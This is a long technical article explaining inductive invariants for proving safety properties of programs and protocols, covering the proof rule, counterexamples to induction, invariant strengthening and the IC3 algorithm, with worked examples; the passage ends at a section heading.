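# Inductive invariants: when checking each step proves a global property, and why the right invariant is hard to find

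## How checks on single steps prove something about every run

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds when a system starts and that no single step of the system can break. Engineers use inductive invariants to prove that programs, chips and network protocols never do a particular bad thing, however long they run and in whatever order events arrive. Alan Turing presented a version of the idea in 1949. Most systems that matter in practice have too many possible runs to inspect, often infinitely many. An inductive invariant replaces that inspection with three checks, each about one state or one step.

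### States, steps and runs

A very small system is enough to define the terms. It has one integer variable, x, which starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step. The claim to prove is that x is never 7.

A *state* is everything the model records about the system at one moment, which here is just the value of x. What the system can do next depends on its current state, not on how it got there. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) calls this history independence. A *step* is a move the model allows from one state to a next state, such as from 4 to 6. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in an allowed initial state and proceeds by steps. For example, 0, 2, 4, 6 is a run. The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 also adds 2 each time, but it is not a run because the system cannot start at 1. A state is *reachable* if it occurs in at least one run, as 6 does but 5 does not.

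The *transition model* formally defines which states exist and which steps are possible. Proofs of this kind are about the model, so they don't cover any step that the real system can take but the model omits.

The claim that x is never 7 is a *safety property*, a claim that something bad never happens, so any violation happens at a definite point in a run. In Lamport's exact version, a run satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite beginning of the run satisfies it. Claims that something good eventually happens, such as that a program finishes, are called *liveness properties* and need other methods.

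An *invariant* is a condition true in every reachable state. In the little system, "x is not 7", "x is even" and "x is not negative" are all invariants. An *inductive invariant* is a stricter kind of invariant. It is true in every initial state, and every step preserves it from any state that satisfies it, reachable or not. "x is even" is an inductive invariant.

### The proof rule

To prove a safety property P, someone proposes a condition I and then makes three checks.

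| Check | In symbols | In the small system, with I = "x is even" |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation: I holds at the start | Init ⇒ I | 0 is even |
| Preservation: every step keeps I true | I ∧ Step ⇒ I′ | if x is even, so is x + 2 |
| Sufficiency: I implies the property wanted | I ⇒ P | no even number is 7 |

Init describes the initial states and Step describes the allowed moves. The arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and I′ means that condition I holds in the next state. The claim "x is not 7" cannot serve as its own I, because a step from 5 takes x to 7. True properties often fail the preservation check in this way.

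Together, the three checks prove that P holds in every state of every run. *State machines* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024) presents the argument to MIT undergraduates as an induction on the length of the run. A run with no steps is a single initial state, where I holds by initiation. Now suppose that I holds in every state of every run with n steps, and take any run with n + 1 steps. Its first n steps form a run in which I holds throughout, so I holds just before the last step, and by preservation it holds after that step too. Therefore I holds in every state of every finite run. It also holds in every state of an endless run, because each such state comes after finitely many steps. By sufficiency, P holds wherever I does.

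Engineers use this rule in practice. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) applies the same three formulas to MongoRaftReconfig, a protocol for changing the configuration of a group of database servers while they keep running. Preservation is called "consecution" there. One inductive invariant was strong enough to prove two separate safety properties.

### Any state, not just the states on one run

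The checker can ignore runs because the preservation check covers any state that satisfies I. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, is explicit that this includes states no execution of the program can reach. The induction would still work if the check covered only reachable states, but the checker would then have to know which states are reachable, and that is the question the proof is meant to help answer.

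Watching a run proves much less. Suppose somebody changes the small system so that from x = 100 it may also drop to 7. An observer who follows forty steps sees 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 80, and finds nothing wrong. The preservation check fails even if no run has reached 100, because 100 is even and 7 is not. Like the observer, a reviewer who approves each step of a proposed run shows only that this run avoids the bad state, which is useful if the system will follow only that run.

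The gap widens with several processes. In an example from Lamport's 2025 book, N processes share a counter that starts at 0. Each process reads the counter, then writes back one more than it read. If they take turns, the counter ends at N. If all of them read before any of them writes, it ends at 1, and every value in between is possible. A tester might see N a thousand times in a row. Lamport warns that a concurrent program can behave correctly for years and then start failing after a small change to the hardware or to another program on the same machine.

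The local checks also take a computer little time. The chapter *Inductive invariants* in *Practical Alloy*, an online book on the modelling language Alloy, gives timings for a model of a file-sharing service with up to ten files and ten access tokens. Checking that every shared file is uploaded and not in the trash took a couple of minutes over runs of unlimited length. The initiation check needs only one state at a time and the preservation check only two, and together they took less than a second.

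### A loop that multiplies

The even-number example is too easy to show what finding an invariant involves. *Gamification of Loop-Invariant Discovery from Code* (Walter, Boskin and colleagues, 2019) uses a better one, a program that multiplies two natural numbers n and m by repeated addition. The program sets res and cnt to 0. While cnt < m, it adds n to res and 1 to cnt. The claim is that when the loop stops, res = n·m. For the proof, a state consists of the values of n, m, cnt and res at the top of the loop, and a step is one pass through the loop.

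The natural candidate is res = n·cnt, meaning the running total equals n times the number of passes so far. Initiation holds because both sides are 0 at the start. Preservation holds because, if the equation is true before a pass, the total afterwards is res + n, which equals n·(cnt + 1), so the equation is still true.

The candidate invariant res = n·cnt is not sufficient to prove that the loop ends with res = n·m. When the loop stops, the test cnt < m is false, so we know only that cnt ≥ m. For example, the state n = 2, m = 3, cnt = 5, res = 10 satisfies the candidate and stops the loop, yet res should be 6. No run reaches this state, but the candidate does not rule it out. The missing condition is cnt ≤ m. It holds at the start because m is a natural number, and each pass preserves it because the body runs only when cnt < m, so adding 1 cannot take cnt past m. When the loop stops, cnt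 ≥ m and cnt ≤ m together give cnt = m, so res = n·cnt becomes res = n·m.

The bound alone is not enough either. From cnt ≤ m, the checker can derive that cnt = m at the end, but nothing about res. *Theory*, a set of University of Washington course notes on program verification, gives an example of the same omission in a program that adds up the whole numbers below n. The invariant at first contained only a bound on the counter, and an automatic solver produced a final state with n = 6 and a total of 16, where the right answer is 15. The program itself was correct, and all three checks passed once its author added the formula for the partial sum to the invariant.

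Walter and colleagues also describe how a single run misleads people looking for invariants. In a run with n = 6 and m = 7, the conditions n = 6 and cnt ≤ 7 are true at every pass. Neither is an invariant of the program, since another user may supply other numbers. Someone who sees only the table of values cannot tell these coincidences from the equation that explains the program.

### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

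In 1949, Turing gave a proof about a loop much like this one. He presented it in a talk, "Checking a large routine", on 24 June at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge (Turing Digital Archive, *AMT/B/8*). Turing wanted the programmer to supply "definite assertions which can be checked individually" (from the paper's opening, quoted in Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification*).

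Leroy's lecture slides *How can we reason about software?* (2021) reproduce Turing's analogy. To check the sum of five four-digit numbers, a person ordinarily has to do the whole sum at once because of the carries. If the sheet also gives the total of each column, the person can confirm that 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29 without looking at the other columns, then finish with one small addition. Turing applied the same idea to a routine that computes the factorial n! using only additions. A table listed what each storage location should contain at each marked point of the routine, and the checker could check its columns independently, in any order.

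Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* redoes the proof in the verification tool Why3. The invariant for the outer loop is that u = r! and 0 ≤ r ≤ n, where r is the counter and u the running product. Like the invariant for multiplication, it combines an equation for the result so far with a bound on the counter. Turing's own table included the equation but not the bound. F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones, whose 1984 commentary appears in Leroy's slides, point out that the table omits r ≤ n, which the final claim strictly needs.

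Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the method general. Floyd attached a proposition to every connection in a flowchart and put a condition on every command: if control enters with the entrance proposition true, it must leave, if it leaves at all, with the exit proposition true. If the proposition at the start of the program is true initially, induction on the number of commands executed shows that each proposition is true whenever control reaches its connection. The condition already covered unreachable states, since Floyd counted as a counterexample any assignment of values to the variables that makes the entrance proposition true and the exit proposition false, even if no run could produce those values. As Lamport observes, Floyd never said that the propositions amount to a single inductive invariant. They do once the state also records where control is. The invariant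 is then that, for each connection, if control is there, the proposition attached to it is true.

Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text and credited Floyd with its essentials. Under Hoare's rule for loops, if the loop body always leaves P true when it starts with P and the loop test both true, then a loop that starts with P true has P true and the test false when it ends.

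Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with q as the quotient so far and r as what remains. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which preserves the invariant x = r + y·q. The loop stops when r < y, so r is then the true remainder, and this time the proof needs no separate bound. The proof does not show that the loop stops. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, but the theorem is still true because, as Hoare acknowledged, it covers only runs that finish.

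### Every true claim about states has an inductive invariant

If P is a claim about single states and is true in every reachable state, a suitable I always exists. Let R be the set of all reachable states, and let I be the condition "the state is in R". This condition passes all three checks. Every initial state is in R, since a run may consist of that state alone. If a state is in R and a step leads from it to a state t, then adding t to the end of the run that reached the first state gives a longer run, so t is also in R. Finally, membership of R implies P, because P is true in every reachable state.

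R is also the smallest inductive invariant, as *Regular Model Checking Upside-Down* (2022) notes for the systems it studies. An inductive invariant holds in every reachable state, so the set of states that satisfy it must include all of R. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) writes the rule in terms of sets, requiring that the initial states lie inside I, that every state reachable in one step from I lies inside I, and that I lies inside P. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) states the consequence that a system whose states are finite lists of true-or-false values is safe if and only if such an I exists.

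This is of almost no practical help. "The state is reachable" passes the first two checks automatically, but the third requires deciding whether any reachable state is bad, which is the original problem. A useful invariant needs a description short enough to write down and simple enough to check, and a set larger than R often has a simpler description. For example, "x is even" includes −4, which the small system never reaches. Similarly, the two conditions for the multiplication loop allow cnt = −2 with res = −4 when n is 2 and m is 3, as Walter and colleagues note. Adding cnt ≥ 0 would exclude that state, but the proof doesn't need it.

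A puzzle in course slides from the University of Illinois has the same feature. A robot lays dominoes on a chessboard that is missing two opposite white corners, and the claim is that it never covers the whole board. Each domino covers one white square and one black, so the robot always covers equal numbers of each, but the full board has two more black squares than white. This equality is enough for the proof, even though it also holds for boards the robot could never produce, such as one with a single white square covered at one end and a single black square at the other.

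Abel and colleagues use the 8 puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide about a three-by-three frame. The tiles start in order except that 7 and 8 are swapped, and the question is whether any sequence of moves can fix this. Half of the 362,880 possible arrangements are reachable, so listing R would take 181,440 entries. The invariant can be stated in one sentence. When the tiles are read row by row, skipping the gap, the number of pairs in the wrong order is odd. A sideways slide does not alter the reading order. A vertical slide moves one tile past exactly two others, which changes the count by 2 or leaves it the same. The starting position has one pair out of order and the solved position has none, so no sequence of moves can solve the puzzle.

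That argument takes a minute to check but is harder to think of, and the lecture notes call choosing an invariant "a bit of an art". Lamport points out that every invariant follows from some inductive one, but adds that people learn to write one down only with practice. Even practice may not be enough, because for some systems the inductive invariant needed has no short description.

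## Why a true property can fail the step check

A counter x that starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step never reaches 7. The condition "x is not 7" still fails the preservation check, because a step from 5 would lead to 7, even though no run reaches 5. A step from a state that satisfies the candidate condition to one that doesn't is called a *counterexample to induction*. In *IC3*, Somenzi and Bradley expect a direct attempt at induction to fail almost everywhere outside a classroom.

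### Two programs that differ in one symbol

Bradley's *Understanding IC3* explains the difficulty with two small programs. Each has two integer variables, x and y, that start at 1, and repeats a single step any number of times. The claim in both cases is that y ≥ 1.

In the first program, each step adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y, so (x, y) takes the values (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7) and so on. Since y never goes down, the claim y ≥ 1 is true. It passes initiation but fails preservation, because the preservation check starts from every state with y ≥ 1, whatever the value of x. One such state is (−5, 1), and a step from there gives (−4, −4).

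Adding the clause x ≥ 0 fixes this. The clause is inductive by itself, since x starts at 1 and only increases. Once x ≥ 0 is established, y ≥ 1 passes the step check, because adding a number that is at least 0 cannot take y below 1. Bradley calls y ≥ 1 inductive *relative to* x ≥ 0, meaning that a step preserves y ≥ 1 whenever x ≥ 0 is true beforehand. The proof has two parts, and the second needs only the result of the first.

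In the second program, a step replaces both x and y with their sum, so the run is (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8). The claim y ≥ 1 fails the step check from the same state as before, x = −5, y = 1. The property x ≥ 0, which repaired the first proof, now fails the check by itself too. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.ProofTools.Strengthen*, ran both programs through an automatic solver, which found the state x = 0, y = −1. This state satisfies x ≥ 0, but the next state is x = −1, y = −1.

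Neither clause is inductive alone, but the two together are. The step sets both variables to x + y, which is at least 1 whenever x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, so both clauses still hold afterward. Although each clause relies on the other, the argument isn't circular, because we assume both clauses for the current state and prove both for the next one. Both are true in the initial state, which is the base case of the induction.

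### Approving clauses one at a time

A reviewer who keeps only the clauses that pass the step check by themselves would reject both clauses of the second program's proposed invariant, although together they prove the claim. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, whose textbook Somenzi and Bradley quote, strongly recommended proving clauses in sequence where possible, but warned that some sets of clauses are inductive only as a whole.

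The preservation check can still be split into one obligation per clause, as in *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (Schultz, Ashton and colleagues, 2024). Each obligation assumes every clause in the current state, so a reviewer who approves one clause cannot ignore later changes to the others. If someone deletes y ≥ 1 from the second program's invariant, the approval of x ≥ 0 no longer holds.

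Bradley points out that, as a shortcut, we can assume the target claim while checking the clauses added to support it. In the second program, x ≥ 0 passes once y ≥ 1 is assumed. The shortcut can fall short, as it does for a program with three variables that all start at 1, where each step sets x to x + z, y to y + z and z to z + x, using the old values throughout. The claim y ≥ 1 now needs z ≥ 0, which needs x ≥ 0, which needs z ≥ 0 again. Even with y ≥ 1 assumed, x ≥ 0 fails after a step from x = 0, z = −1, and z ≥ 0 fails after a step from x = −1, z = 0, so the two supporting clauses have to be added together.

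Sometimes a better choice of clause removes the circularity. A clause-by-clause proof of the second program seemed impossible to Bradley without assuming the target property. That is right for the clauses x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, but the program also has the invariant x = y. Every step preserves x = y from any state, because both variables receive the same sum. Once x = y is proved, each step is known to double y, so y ≥ 1 can be proved next.

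Circular dependencies between clauses also occur in invariants for large protocols. Schultz and colleagues wrote an invariant for a detailed model of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across servers. One of its 39 clauses sets a rule for how the servers' logs must match, and another applies the same rule to log entries in messages still on the network. Each clause depends on the other because servers copy entries from their logs into messages and back. Such circular dependencies appeared in many places in the proof. In a simpler model of Raft, three clauses about entries the servers had committed depended on each other in a circle.

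### An abort order without a flag

Two-phase commit is a protocol for making a change on several machines or on none of them. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which each machine (node) votes yes or no. A coordinator orders the nodes to commit if all of them voted yes, and to abort if any voted no or failed. Nodes may fail at any time, and a node that votes no may abort immediately. A flag in the model starts as false and becomes true when a node votes no or fails.

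The safety property has three parts:

- No node has committed while another has aborted.
- If any node has committed, all nodes voted yes.
- If any node has aborted, the flag is true.

Suppose an abort order has been sent to node 1, the flag is false, and everything else is as it was at the start. This state satisfies the safety property because all three parts concern nodes that have committed or aborted, and no node has done either. But when node 1 carries out the order, it aborts while the flag is false, which violates the third part.

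No run reaches the first of these states, because the coordinator orders an abort only after a no vote or a failure, and either event sets the flag. But the safety property allows the state because it restricts only final decisions, not orders. The obvious fix is to add the clause "if an abort order is out, the flag is true", but this clause also fails the step check, from a state where a node has voted no, the flag is false and the coordinator has not yet acted. A second clause, "if any node has voted no or failed, the flag is true", rules out that state and is inductive on its own as long as no step clears the flag. With both clauses added, the third part of the safety property passes, since a node aborts only on an order or after its own no vote.

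### Three causes of a failed check

A counterexample to induction shows that the proposed proof fails, but the property may still be true. In *Ivy*, Padon, McMillan and colleagues describe a tool that draws each counterexample as a diagram and leaves the diagnosis to the user. The user can then correct the model or the property, remove a wrong clause from the proposed invariant, or add a clause to it. The right choice depends on what the system can do before and after the failing step.

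| Cause | Can a run reach the first state? | Can a violation follow from the second? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real fault | Yes | Yes | Correct the system, or the model or property if the mistake is there |
| An added clause that is false in a reachable state | Yes | No | Remove or weaken the clause |
| A condition too weak to exclude unreachable states | No | Either | Usually, add a clause that excludes the first state |

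The conditions in Bradley's programs and in the abort order without a flag were too weak, but the step check can also fail because a clause is false. One such clause in two-phase commit is "if an abort order is out, not every node voted yes". It seems reasonable, and a language model that tried to write the whole invariant often included it. Suppose every node votes yes and then one crashes. The coordinator correctly orders an abort, which violates the clause. Adding more true clauses cannot make the step check pass, because the state before the order is reachable and every true clause holds in it.

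Two causes of a failed step check can look alike, as in a leader-election protocol that Padon and colleagues studied. The nodes form a ring, and each sends its identification number to the next. A node passes on numbers higher than its own and drops lower ones. A node that receives its own number declares itself leader, and there should never be two leaders. The first version of the model omitted the requirement that the numbers be different. A search of runs up to four steps long found a case where two nodes shared a number, each treated the other's message as its own, and both became leader.

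Once the model required nodes to have different numbers, a search of runs up to ten steps found no violation, but the safety property still failed the preservation check. In the counterexample, the node with the lower number was already leader, and the node with the higher number was about to receive its own number back and become a second leader. The earlier failure followed the same pattern but was a real fault. This counterexample starts from an unreachable state, because the node with the higher number would have dropped the other's message.

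A counterexample to induction contains only two states and the step between them. It doesn't show whether any run reaches the first state, which depends on all the system's runs, or whether a violation can follow from the second, which depends on everything that might happen afterwards. A search from the initial states can prove that some run reaches the first state by finding one. But finding no such run within ten steps doesn't rule out a longer one.

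Knowing which clause the step breaks helps a little, but that clause may not be the faulty one. In Bradley's second program, the step from x = 0, y = −1 breaks x ≥ 0. That clause is true, but the check fails because y ≥ 1 is missing.

The counterexample does narrow the possibilities, because the next candidate must be false in the first state or true in both (Fan, Yu and colleagues, *LimICE*, 2026). If the second state violates the safety property, no correct invariant can include it, so the next candidate must exclude the first state. If the second state breaks only an added clause, the right repair may be either to exclude the first state or to include the second. Some algorithms that learn invariants record the pair of states and leave both repairs open, so the checker doesn't have to pick one without knowing which is right (*Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, 2019).

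The same property can also fail the check for more than one reason. *Counterexamples To Induction*, teaching notes for the modelling tool Forge, checks binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range from low to high. The property is that if the value is in the list, it lies within the current range. The check first fails because of a real bug in the usual midpoint formula, (low + high) / 2, which goes wrong when the sum is larger than the machine can store. With 32-bit numbers, 2.5 billion plus 3 billion wraps round to about 1.2 billion, and half of that is far outside the range. The notes then assume a list short enough to avoid the bug, and the check fails again, this time from a state that no search reaches.

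### How large a correct invariant can be

Every inductive invariant must include all the reachable states. To prove the property, it must also exclude every state that can lead to a violation, no matter how many steps that takes. If it included such a state, preservation would require it to include each next state on the path to the violation, and finally the violating state itself, so the sufficiency check would fail.

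Somenzi and Bradley describe the strongest correct invariant, which admits only the reachable states, and the weakest, which admits every state except those that can lead to a violation. When the property is true, the weakest invariant passes all three checks because no initial state can lead to a violation, any state that can step to an excluded state is itself excluded, and every violating state is excluded.

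Bradley's first program is simple enough to write out both extremes, with the usual invariant between them.

| Invariant for the first program | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strongest | x ≥ 1 and y = 1 + x(x − 1)/2 |
| Bradley's | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 |
| Weakest | y ≥ 1 and, if x is negative, y ≥ 1 + x(x − 1)/2 |

The weakest condition can be worked out from an example. From x = −5, the next five steps subtract 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from y, a total of 15, and after that y never falls again, so y stays at or above 1 if it starts at 16 or more. A correct invariant may include the state x = −5, y = 16, which is unreachable but harmless, but it must exclude x = −5, y = 1. The weakest and strongest invariants both need a quadratic formula, while Bradley's condition needs only two comparisons.

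A condition between the two extremes can still fail. Adding only x = −5, y = 16 to the reachable states gives a set that contains every reachable state and no state that violates the property. But the next state, x = −4, y = 11, is outside the set, so preservation fails.

In some systems, only one invariant works. Somenzi and Bradley give an example with four states, here called A, B, C and D. The system starts in A and stays there. From B it can move to C, from C it moves to D, and D violates the property. Only A is reachable, and B and C can both lead to D, so the only correct invariant is "the state is A". The property "not D" fails the step check because C leads to D. The stronger condition "neither C nor D" also fails, because B can lead to C.

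### Why a stronger condition can be harder to prove

Adding a clause to the invariant lets the checker assume more about the current state in the preservation check, but it must also prove more about the next state. The extra assumption often makes the proof possible, as x ≥ 0 did in the first program. The extra obligation can also cause a proof that previously succeeded to fail.

For example, the condition x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 is inductive for the first program. The values that y takes are 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, so "y is not 3" is true in every reachable state. Adding this clause makes the condition fail the step check, because the unreachable state x = 1, y = 2 satisfies all three clauses and leads in one step to x = 2, y = 3. Keeping the new clause would require adding others that exclude that state, although none of them are needed to prove y ≥ 1.

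A clause that excludes only the latest counterexample tends to fail the step check too. If we exclude only the state x = −5, y = 1, the check fails from x = −6, y = 7, which leads to it in one step. The state x = −7, y = 14 leads to that one, and the chain goes back without end. The clause x ≥ 0 excludes the whole chain because all these states have negative x, which makes them unreachable.

*Candidate Strengthening*, an OCamlPro tutorial for the induction checker mikino, gives a longer example. A program processes a list in groups of g items. Its position i starts at 0 and increases by g until it reaches or passes the length of the list, which is a multiple of g. The property to prove is that the program stops exactly at the end of the list. In the first counterexample, the list has length 0, i = −1 and g = 2, so the next position is 1, which is past the end.

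The tutorial adds the clause i ≥ 0. This clause fails because the checker finds a state with i = 0 and g = −1. The program rejects any g below 1 when it starts, but no clause yet requires g to be at least 1. The tutorial then adds two clauses, that g is positive and that the length is a multiple of g. Both pass because g and the length never change. The original claim still fails from the state with i = 3, g = 2 and a length of 4.

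OCamlPro warns strongly against ending such a sequence by writing the missing fact into the model's rule for a step, so that the checker considers only steps from states where i ≥ 0. If the supposed fact were wrong, the altered rule would exclude steps that the real program can take, and the proof would no longer be about that program. Forge's notes warn of the extreme case, a model so restricted that it has no initial state or no possible step. The initiation check passes for any property if there is no initial state, and so does the preservation check if there is no possible step. The notes therefore advise confirming that the model has at least one initial state and at least one possible step.

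The list program still lacks the clause that i is a multiple of g. With that clause, the proof by hand is short. If i and the length are both multiples of g and i is smaller, then i + g cannot be greater than the length, so the program cannot overshoot. In the tutorial, OCamlPro added the clause and reran the check with a five-second limit, and this time the solver timed out. Divisibility by a variable belongs to a kind of arithmetic for which no procedure can settle every question, and OCamlPro did not expect a longer limit to help.

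## How an invariant is strengthened, by hand and by algorithm

To strengthen a property by hand, a person does the preservation check, looks at the counterexample, works out why no run of the system reaches its first state, adds that reason to the property as a clause, and checks again. A solver can do the checking, but the check doesn't provide the reason. Algorithms that search for invariants differ mainly in where they get it.

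### Finding the reason by hand

*Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis, 2022) uses a lock service as an example. Each server has one lock. A client can take the lock if the server's record says it is free, and can give it back. Two clients should never hold the same lock. This property is true, but the preservation check fails from a state in which client 1 holds the lock while the server's record says it is free, because client 2 can then take it too.

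No run reaches this state, because a server marks its lock as taken when it gives the lock to a client. This reason can be written as a clause, "if a lock is free, no client holds it", and adding it makes the check pass. A client can take only a free lock, which by the new clause no other client holds. When a client returns a lock, the lock becomes free, and by the original property no second client was holding it. Without that property, the new clause would fail the check, because one of two holders could return the lock while the other kept it.

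The counterexample involved two particular clients and one lock, but the clause covers any number of clients and locks. Researchers use the term *generalisation* for this step from one state to a clause that excludes many.

### Excluding one state at a time

An algorithm can simply exclude the first state, s, of each counterexample, without looking for a reason to exclude it. It starts with the property, adds the clause "the state is not s", and repeats the check. As Somenzi and Bradley explain in their tutorial slides, a state that can lead to a violation is in effect bad too, so the set of bad states grows backwards from the violations. This is called *backward blocking*. In a finite system, it ends either when no counterexample is left, so the condition is inductive, or when the algorithm has to exclude an initial state, which means that some run violates the property.

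The method is correct but can be extremely slow. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* gives an example with a short invariant that backward blocking takes exponentially many rounds to find. The system stores a number in n bits, x1 to xn. The number starts at 0, and each step adds any even amount, dropping any carry that does not fit. Which bit is lowest depends on n switches, c1 to cn. Exactly one switch is on, and the switches never change during a run. If c1 is on, x1 is the lowest bit. If c2 is on, x2 is the lowest bit and x1 is the highest, and so on.

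The property is that the bits are never all 1. It holds because the number stays even, so its lowest bit is always 0. The invariant needs one clause for each switch: if c1 is on, x1 = 0; if c2 is on, x2 = 0; and so on up to n.

Suppose n = 4 and c1 is on. Adding 8 to 7 (0111 in binary) gives 15 (1111), which violates the property, so backward blocking excludes 7. But 1, 3, 5, 9, 11 and 13 can also reach 15 in one step, and the algorithm has to exclude each separately. Repeating this for the other three switches brings the total to 28 rounds. For n = 32, the algorithm needs about 69 billion rounds to find an invariant with 32 clauses.

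### Excluding many states at once

To generalise from the state 0111 with c1 on, the algorithm writes the state as a list of facts, called *literals*: x4 = 0, x3 = 1, x2 = 1, x1 = 1, c1 is on, and c2, c3 and c4 are off. Excluding the state means adding a clause that requires at least one of these literals to be false. A shorter list matches more states, so its clause excludes more. The algorithm tries removing each literal in turn, and leaves it out if the shorter list still matches no state that the system can reach in at most one step.

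The facts about x4, x3 and x2 can be dropped, because no even number matches the list whatever those three bits are. The fact x1 = 1 has to stay, because without it the list would match an initial state. The facts that c2, c3 and c4 are off can also be dropped, but "c1 is on" has to stay, since x1 may be 1 when another bit is the lowest. This leaves "x1 = 1 and c1 is on". Negating it gives the clause "if c1 is on, x1 = 0", which is one of the four clauses of the invariant and excludes all eight odd numbers at once.

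Each round now finds a whole clause of the invariant, so n rounds are enough. Each round tests every literal once, so the total is on the order of n² checks. For n = 32 that is one or two thousand checks, compared with 69 billion rounds.

This works so well because every reachable state is at most one step from the start, since the system can go from 0 straight to any even number. A clause that passes the one-step test therefore holds in every reachable state. For systems like this, *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* proves that the method needs at most n·m checks, where n is now the number of variables and m the number of clauses in the invariant. The proof also requires that each clause only forbids certain variables from all being true together, as "not both c1 and x1" does.

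### Excluding too much

In most systems, some states take many steps to reach, and a clause that is true after one step may be false later. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hardware security. Two copies of a controller receive the same input a, and a second input b that may differ between the copies only when a is zero. Each copy starts in an idle state, loads a counter, counts down in a working state, moves to a done state and then signals that it has finished. The property to prove is that both copies signal at the same time, so the timing reveals nothing about the difference in b.

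The algorithm searches backwards from a violation and finds states where copy 1 is done and copy 2 is still working. After one step from the start, a copy can only be idle or working, so removing literals under the one-step test produces the clause "copy 1 is not done". This clause excludes those states, but also states that every completed computation passes through. If backward blocking adds it permanently, the algorithm can never reach a correct invariant.

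A better clause is that both copies are in the same state. It holds because both counters load 0 when a is zero and the same b otherwise. It is inductive together with the clauses that the counters are equal and that the finish signals are equal. The one-step test does not distinguish the good clause from the bad one, since both are true after one step.

### IC3

Bradley's algorithm IC3, also called property-directed reachability or PDR, copes with bad generalisations by recording how many steps each clause is known to hold for. It keeps a sequence of conditions F0, F1, F2 and so on up to Fk, called *frames*. Each frame is a set of clauses, and a state is in a frame if it satisfies all of them. Course slides from TU Graz (2026) give four requirements:

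- F0 contains exactly the initial states.
- Every state in a frame is also in the next frame.
- Every state in a frame satisfies the property.
- Every step from a state in one frame leads to a state in the next.

So F3, for example, contains every state the system can reach in at most three steps, and usually some unreachable states too.

If two adjacent frames are equal, the proof is finished. Suppose F3 = F4. Every step from a state in F3 leads to a state in F4, which is the same set, so no step leaves F3. The initial states are in F0 and therefore in F3, and every state in F3 satisfies the property. So F3 passes all three checks for an inductive invariant.

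The algorithm first confirms that no run of zero or one steps violates the property. It then sets F1 to the property and repeats the following procedure.

1. Look for a state s in the last frame, Fk, from which one step violates the property.
2. If there is such a state, look for another state in the previous frame that leads to s. If there is none, generalise from s and add the resulting clause to F1 and every later frame up to Fk. If there is one, exclude that predecessor first, in the same way but one frame earlier. If this search arrives at an initial state, the property is false, and the chain of states is a run that violates it.
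3. When no such state s is left, add a new frame containing only the property. Then push clauses forward: copy a clause from one frame to the next if every step from the earlier frame leads to a state that satisfies the clause.
4. If two adjacent frames are equal, stop. Otherwise go back to the first step.

*CIll* (2026) names the two main phases *blocking*, which excludes states, and *propagation*, which pushes clauses forward. While removing literals, IC3 can also assume that the clause under test is true before the step. This is induction relative to a frame, and it often lets IC3 remove more literals.

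Somenzi and Bradley trace the algorithm on their four-state system, in which only A is reachable, B can lead to itself or to C, and C leads to the violation D. Two bits encode the states, with A as 00, B as 01, C as 11 and D as 10. The first frame, F1, contains A, B and C, and the first state to exclude is C. Its literals are "first bit 1" and "second bit 1". The algorithm can drop either literal, since neither bit is 1 after one step from A, but the choice affects its later steps.

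| | IC3 learns "the second bit is 0" | IC3 learns "the first bit is 0" |
|---|---|---|
| States left in F1 | A | A and B |
| States in F2 when added | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Pushing the clause to F2 | Succeeds, leaving only A | Fails, because B leads to C |
| What follows | F1 = F2, so the proof is complete | C has to be excluded again, this time from F2 |

With the second choice, IC3 looks for a predecessor of C in F1 and finds B. No other state leads to B, so IC3 can exclude it, and generalising gives the clause "the second bit is 0". IC3 adds this clause to both frames, which then contain only A. The unlucky choice added a round, but the proof still succeeded. The clause "the first bit is 0" applied only to the first frame. In the same way, IC3 can learn that copy 1 of the controller is not done, keep the clause in F1 and later fail to push it further.

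An earlier algorithm by Bradley and Zohar Manna did not use frames. It added a clause only if the clause was inductive given the property and the clauses already found. When no such clause existed, it excluded a single state, as backward blocking does. In the four-state system, swapping the codes of C and D is enough to ensure that no such clause exists. C is then 10, and the clause that excludes it has two shorter versions. "The first bit is 0" is not inductive because B leads to C, and "the second bit is 1" is false in the initial state.

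Bradley introduced frames partly to deal with clauses that are inductive only together, like x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 in one of his two small programs. IC3 can learn such clauses one at a time, because each only has to hold for a limited number of steps. Once they are in the same frame, they can support each other as the algorithm pushes them forward. If some are too specific, that support fails at a later frame and the search continues.

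Given enough time and memory, the search always ends in a finite system, because each frame contains the one before it and the frames can grow only until there are no states left to add. The search produces either an inductive invariant or a run that reaches a violation. As *IC3-Evolve* (2026) points out, a separate program can check the invariant or replay the run, so nobody has to trust the search.

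IC3 often makes hundreds or thousands of small queries a second, each about a single step. Much of its speed depends on which literals it removes, and there is no settled rule for choosing them. *A-IC3* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) learns during the search which of several strategies works best. Fan and colleagues give a language model the hardware design and ask it to propose clauses. The model proposed that the two controllers are always in the same state. Solvers check each proposal before adding it to a frame, so a bad one wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong.

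### Starting with too many clauses

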